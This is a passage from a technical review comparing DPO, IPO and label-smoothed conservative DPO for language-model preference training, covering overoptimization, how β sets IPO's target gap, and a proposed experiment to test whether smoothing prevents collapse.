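| Agarwal and colleagues | about 7 epochs, scored throughout | summed | yes | far more stable |
| Fisch and colleagues | about 5 epochs, best checkpoint | summed | no | both worse than distillation |
| Hugging Face | 1 epoch | averaged | no | about equal |
| SimPO tables | 1 epoch | summed | no | mixed |

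Comparing policies at the same distance from the reference removes part of the contradiction. Tang and colleagues did this for several losses and, as *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* summarizes, found that DPO and IPO generally give a similar trade-off between KL divergence and performance. This is compatible with DPO's collapse in the long run. If quality first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from the reference, the two losses can follow nearly the same curve, but IPO stops near the peak while DPO continues past it.

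Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found such a curve earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, when they trained Pythia models on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Under all three losses, quality fell once the policy had moved too far from the reference, though IPO seemed less prone to this. The decline often began before the end of the first epoch. Agarwal and colleagues later found the same for DPO, which peaked at step 2,000, after 64,000 pairs or about 70% of one epoch. In their experiment, however, IPO stayed stable for the whole run.

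The choice of β could explain why IPO declined in one study and not in the other. With summed log-probabilities, the original version of IPO has a target gap of 50 at β = 0.01 and 1 at β = 0.5. A target of 50 lets the policy move almost as far as DPO eventually did, so a finite target can be too large to prevent overoptimization. Using the same β for DPO and IPO does not tune them equally. At β = 0.1, for example, IPO's original target is a gap of 5, which DPO passes when it gives the recorded preference a probability of only 62%.

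A decline within the first epoch also needs a different explanation from one in the fifth. The model sees each pair only once during the first epoch, so it cannot repeatedly raise its margin on the same label until later epochs. But what it learns from one pair, such as favouring a certain style or length, can already increase its margins on many others.

### The missing test of label smoothing

None of these comparisons of DPO and IPO includes conservative DPO, so the main evidence on smoothing still comes from Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, in which conservative DPO had lower win rates than plain DPO. They did not measure log-ratios or the effects of training for several epochs, so they did not test the case where smoothing should help most.

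The run by Agarwal and colleagues would be easy to repeat with a smoothed loss. At β = 0.5 and ε = 0.09, conservative DPO has its optimum at a gap of about 4.7, the same gap that IPO had at the end of training. If conservative DPO also stayed stable for 20,000 steps, that would suggest a finite optimum is enough to prevent the collapse. If it collapsed, the cause would more likely be something that smoothing doesn't change, such as a fall in the probability of both responses.
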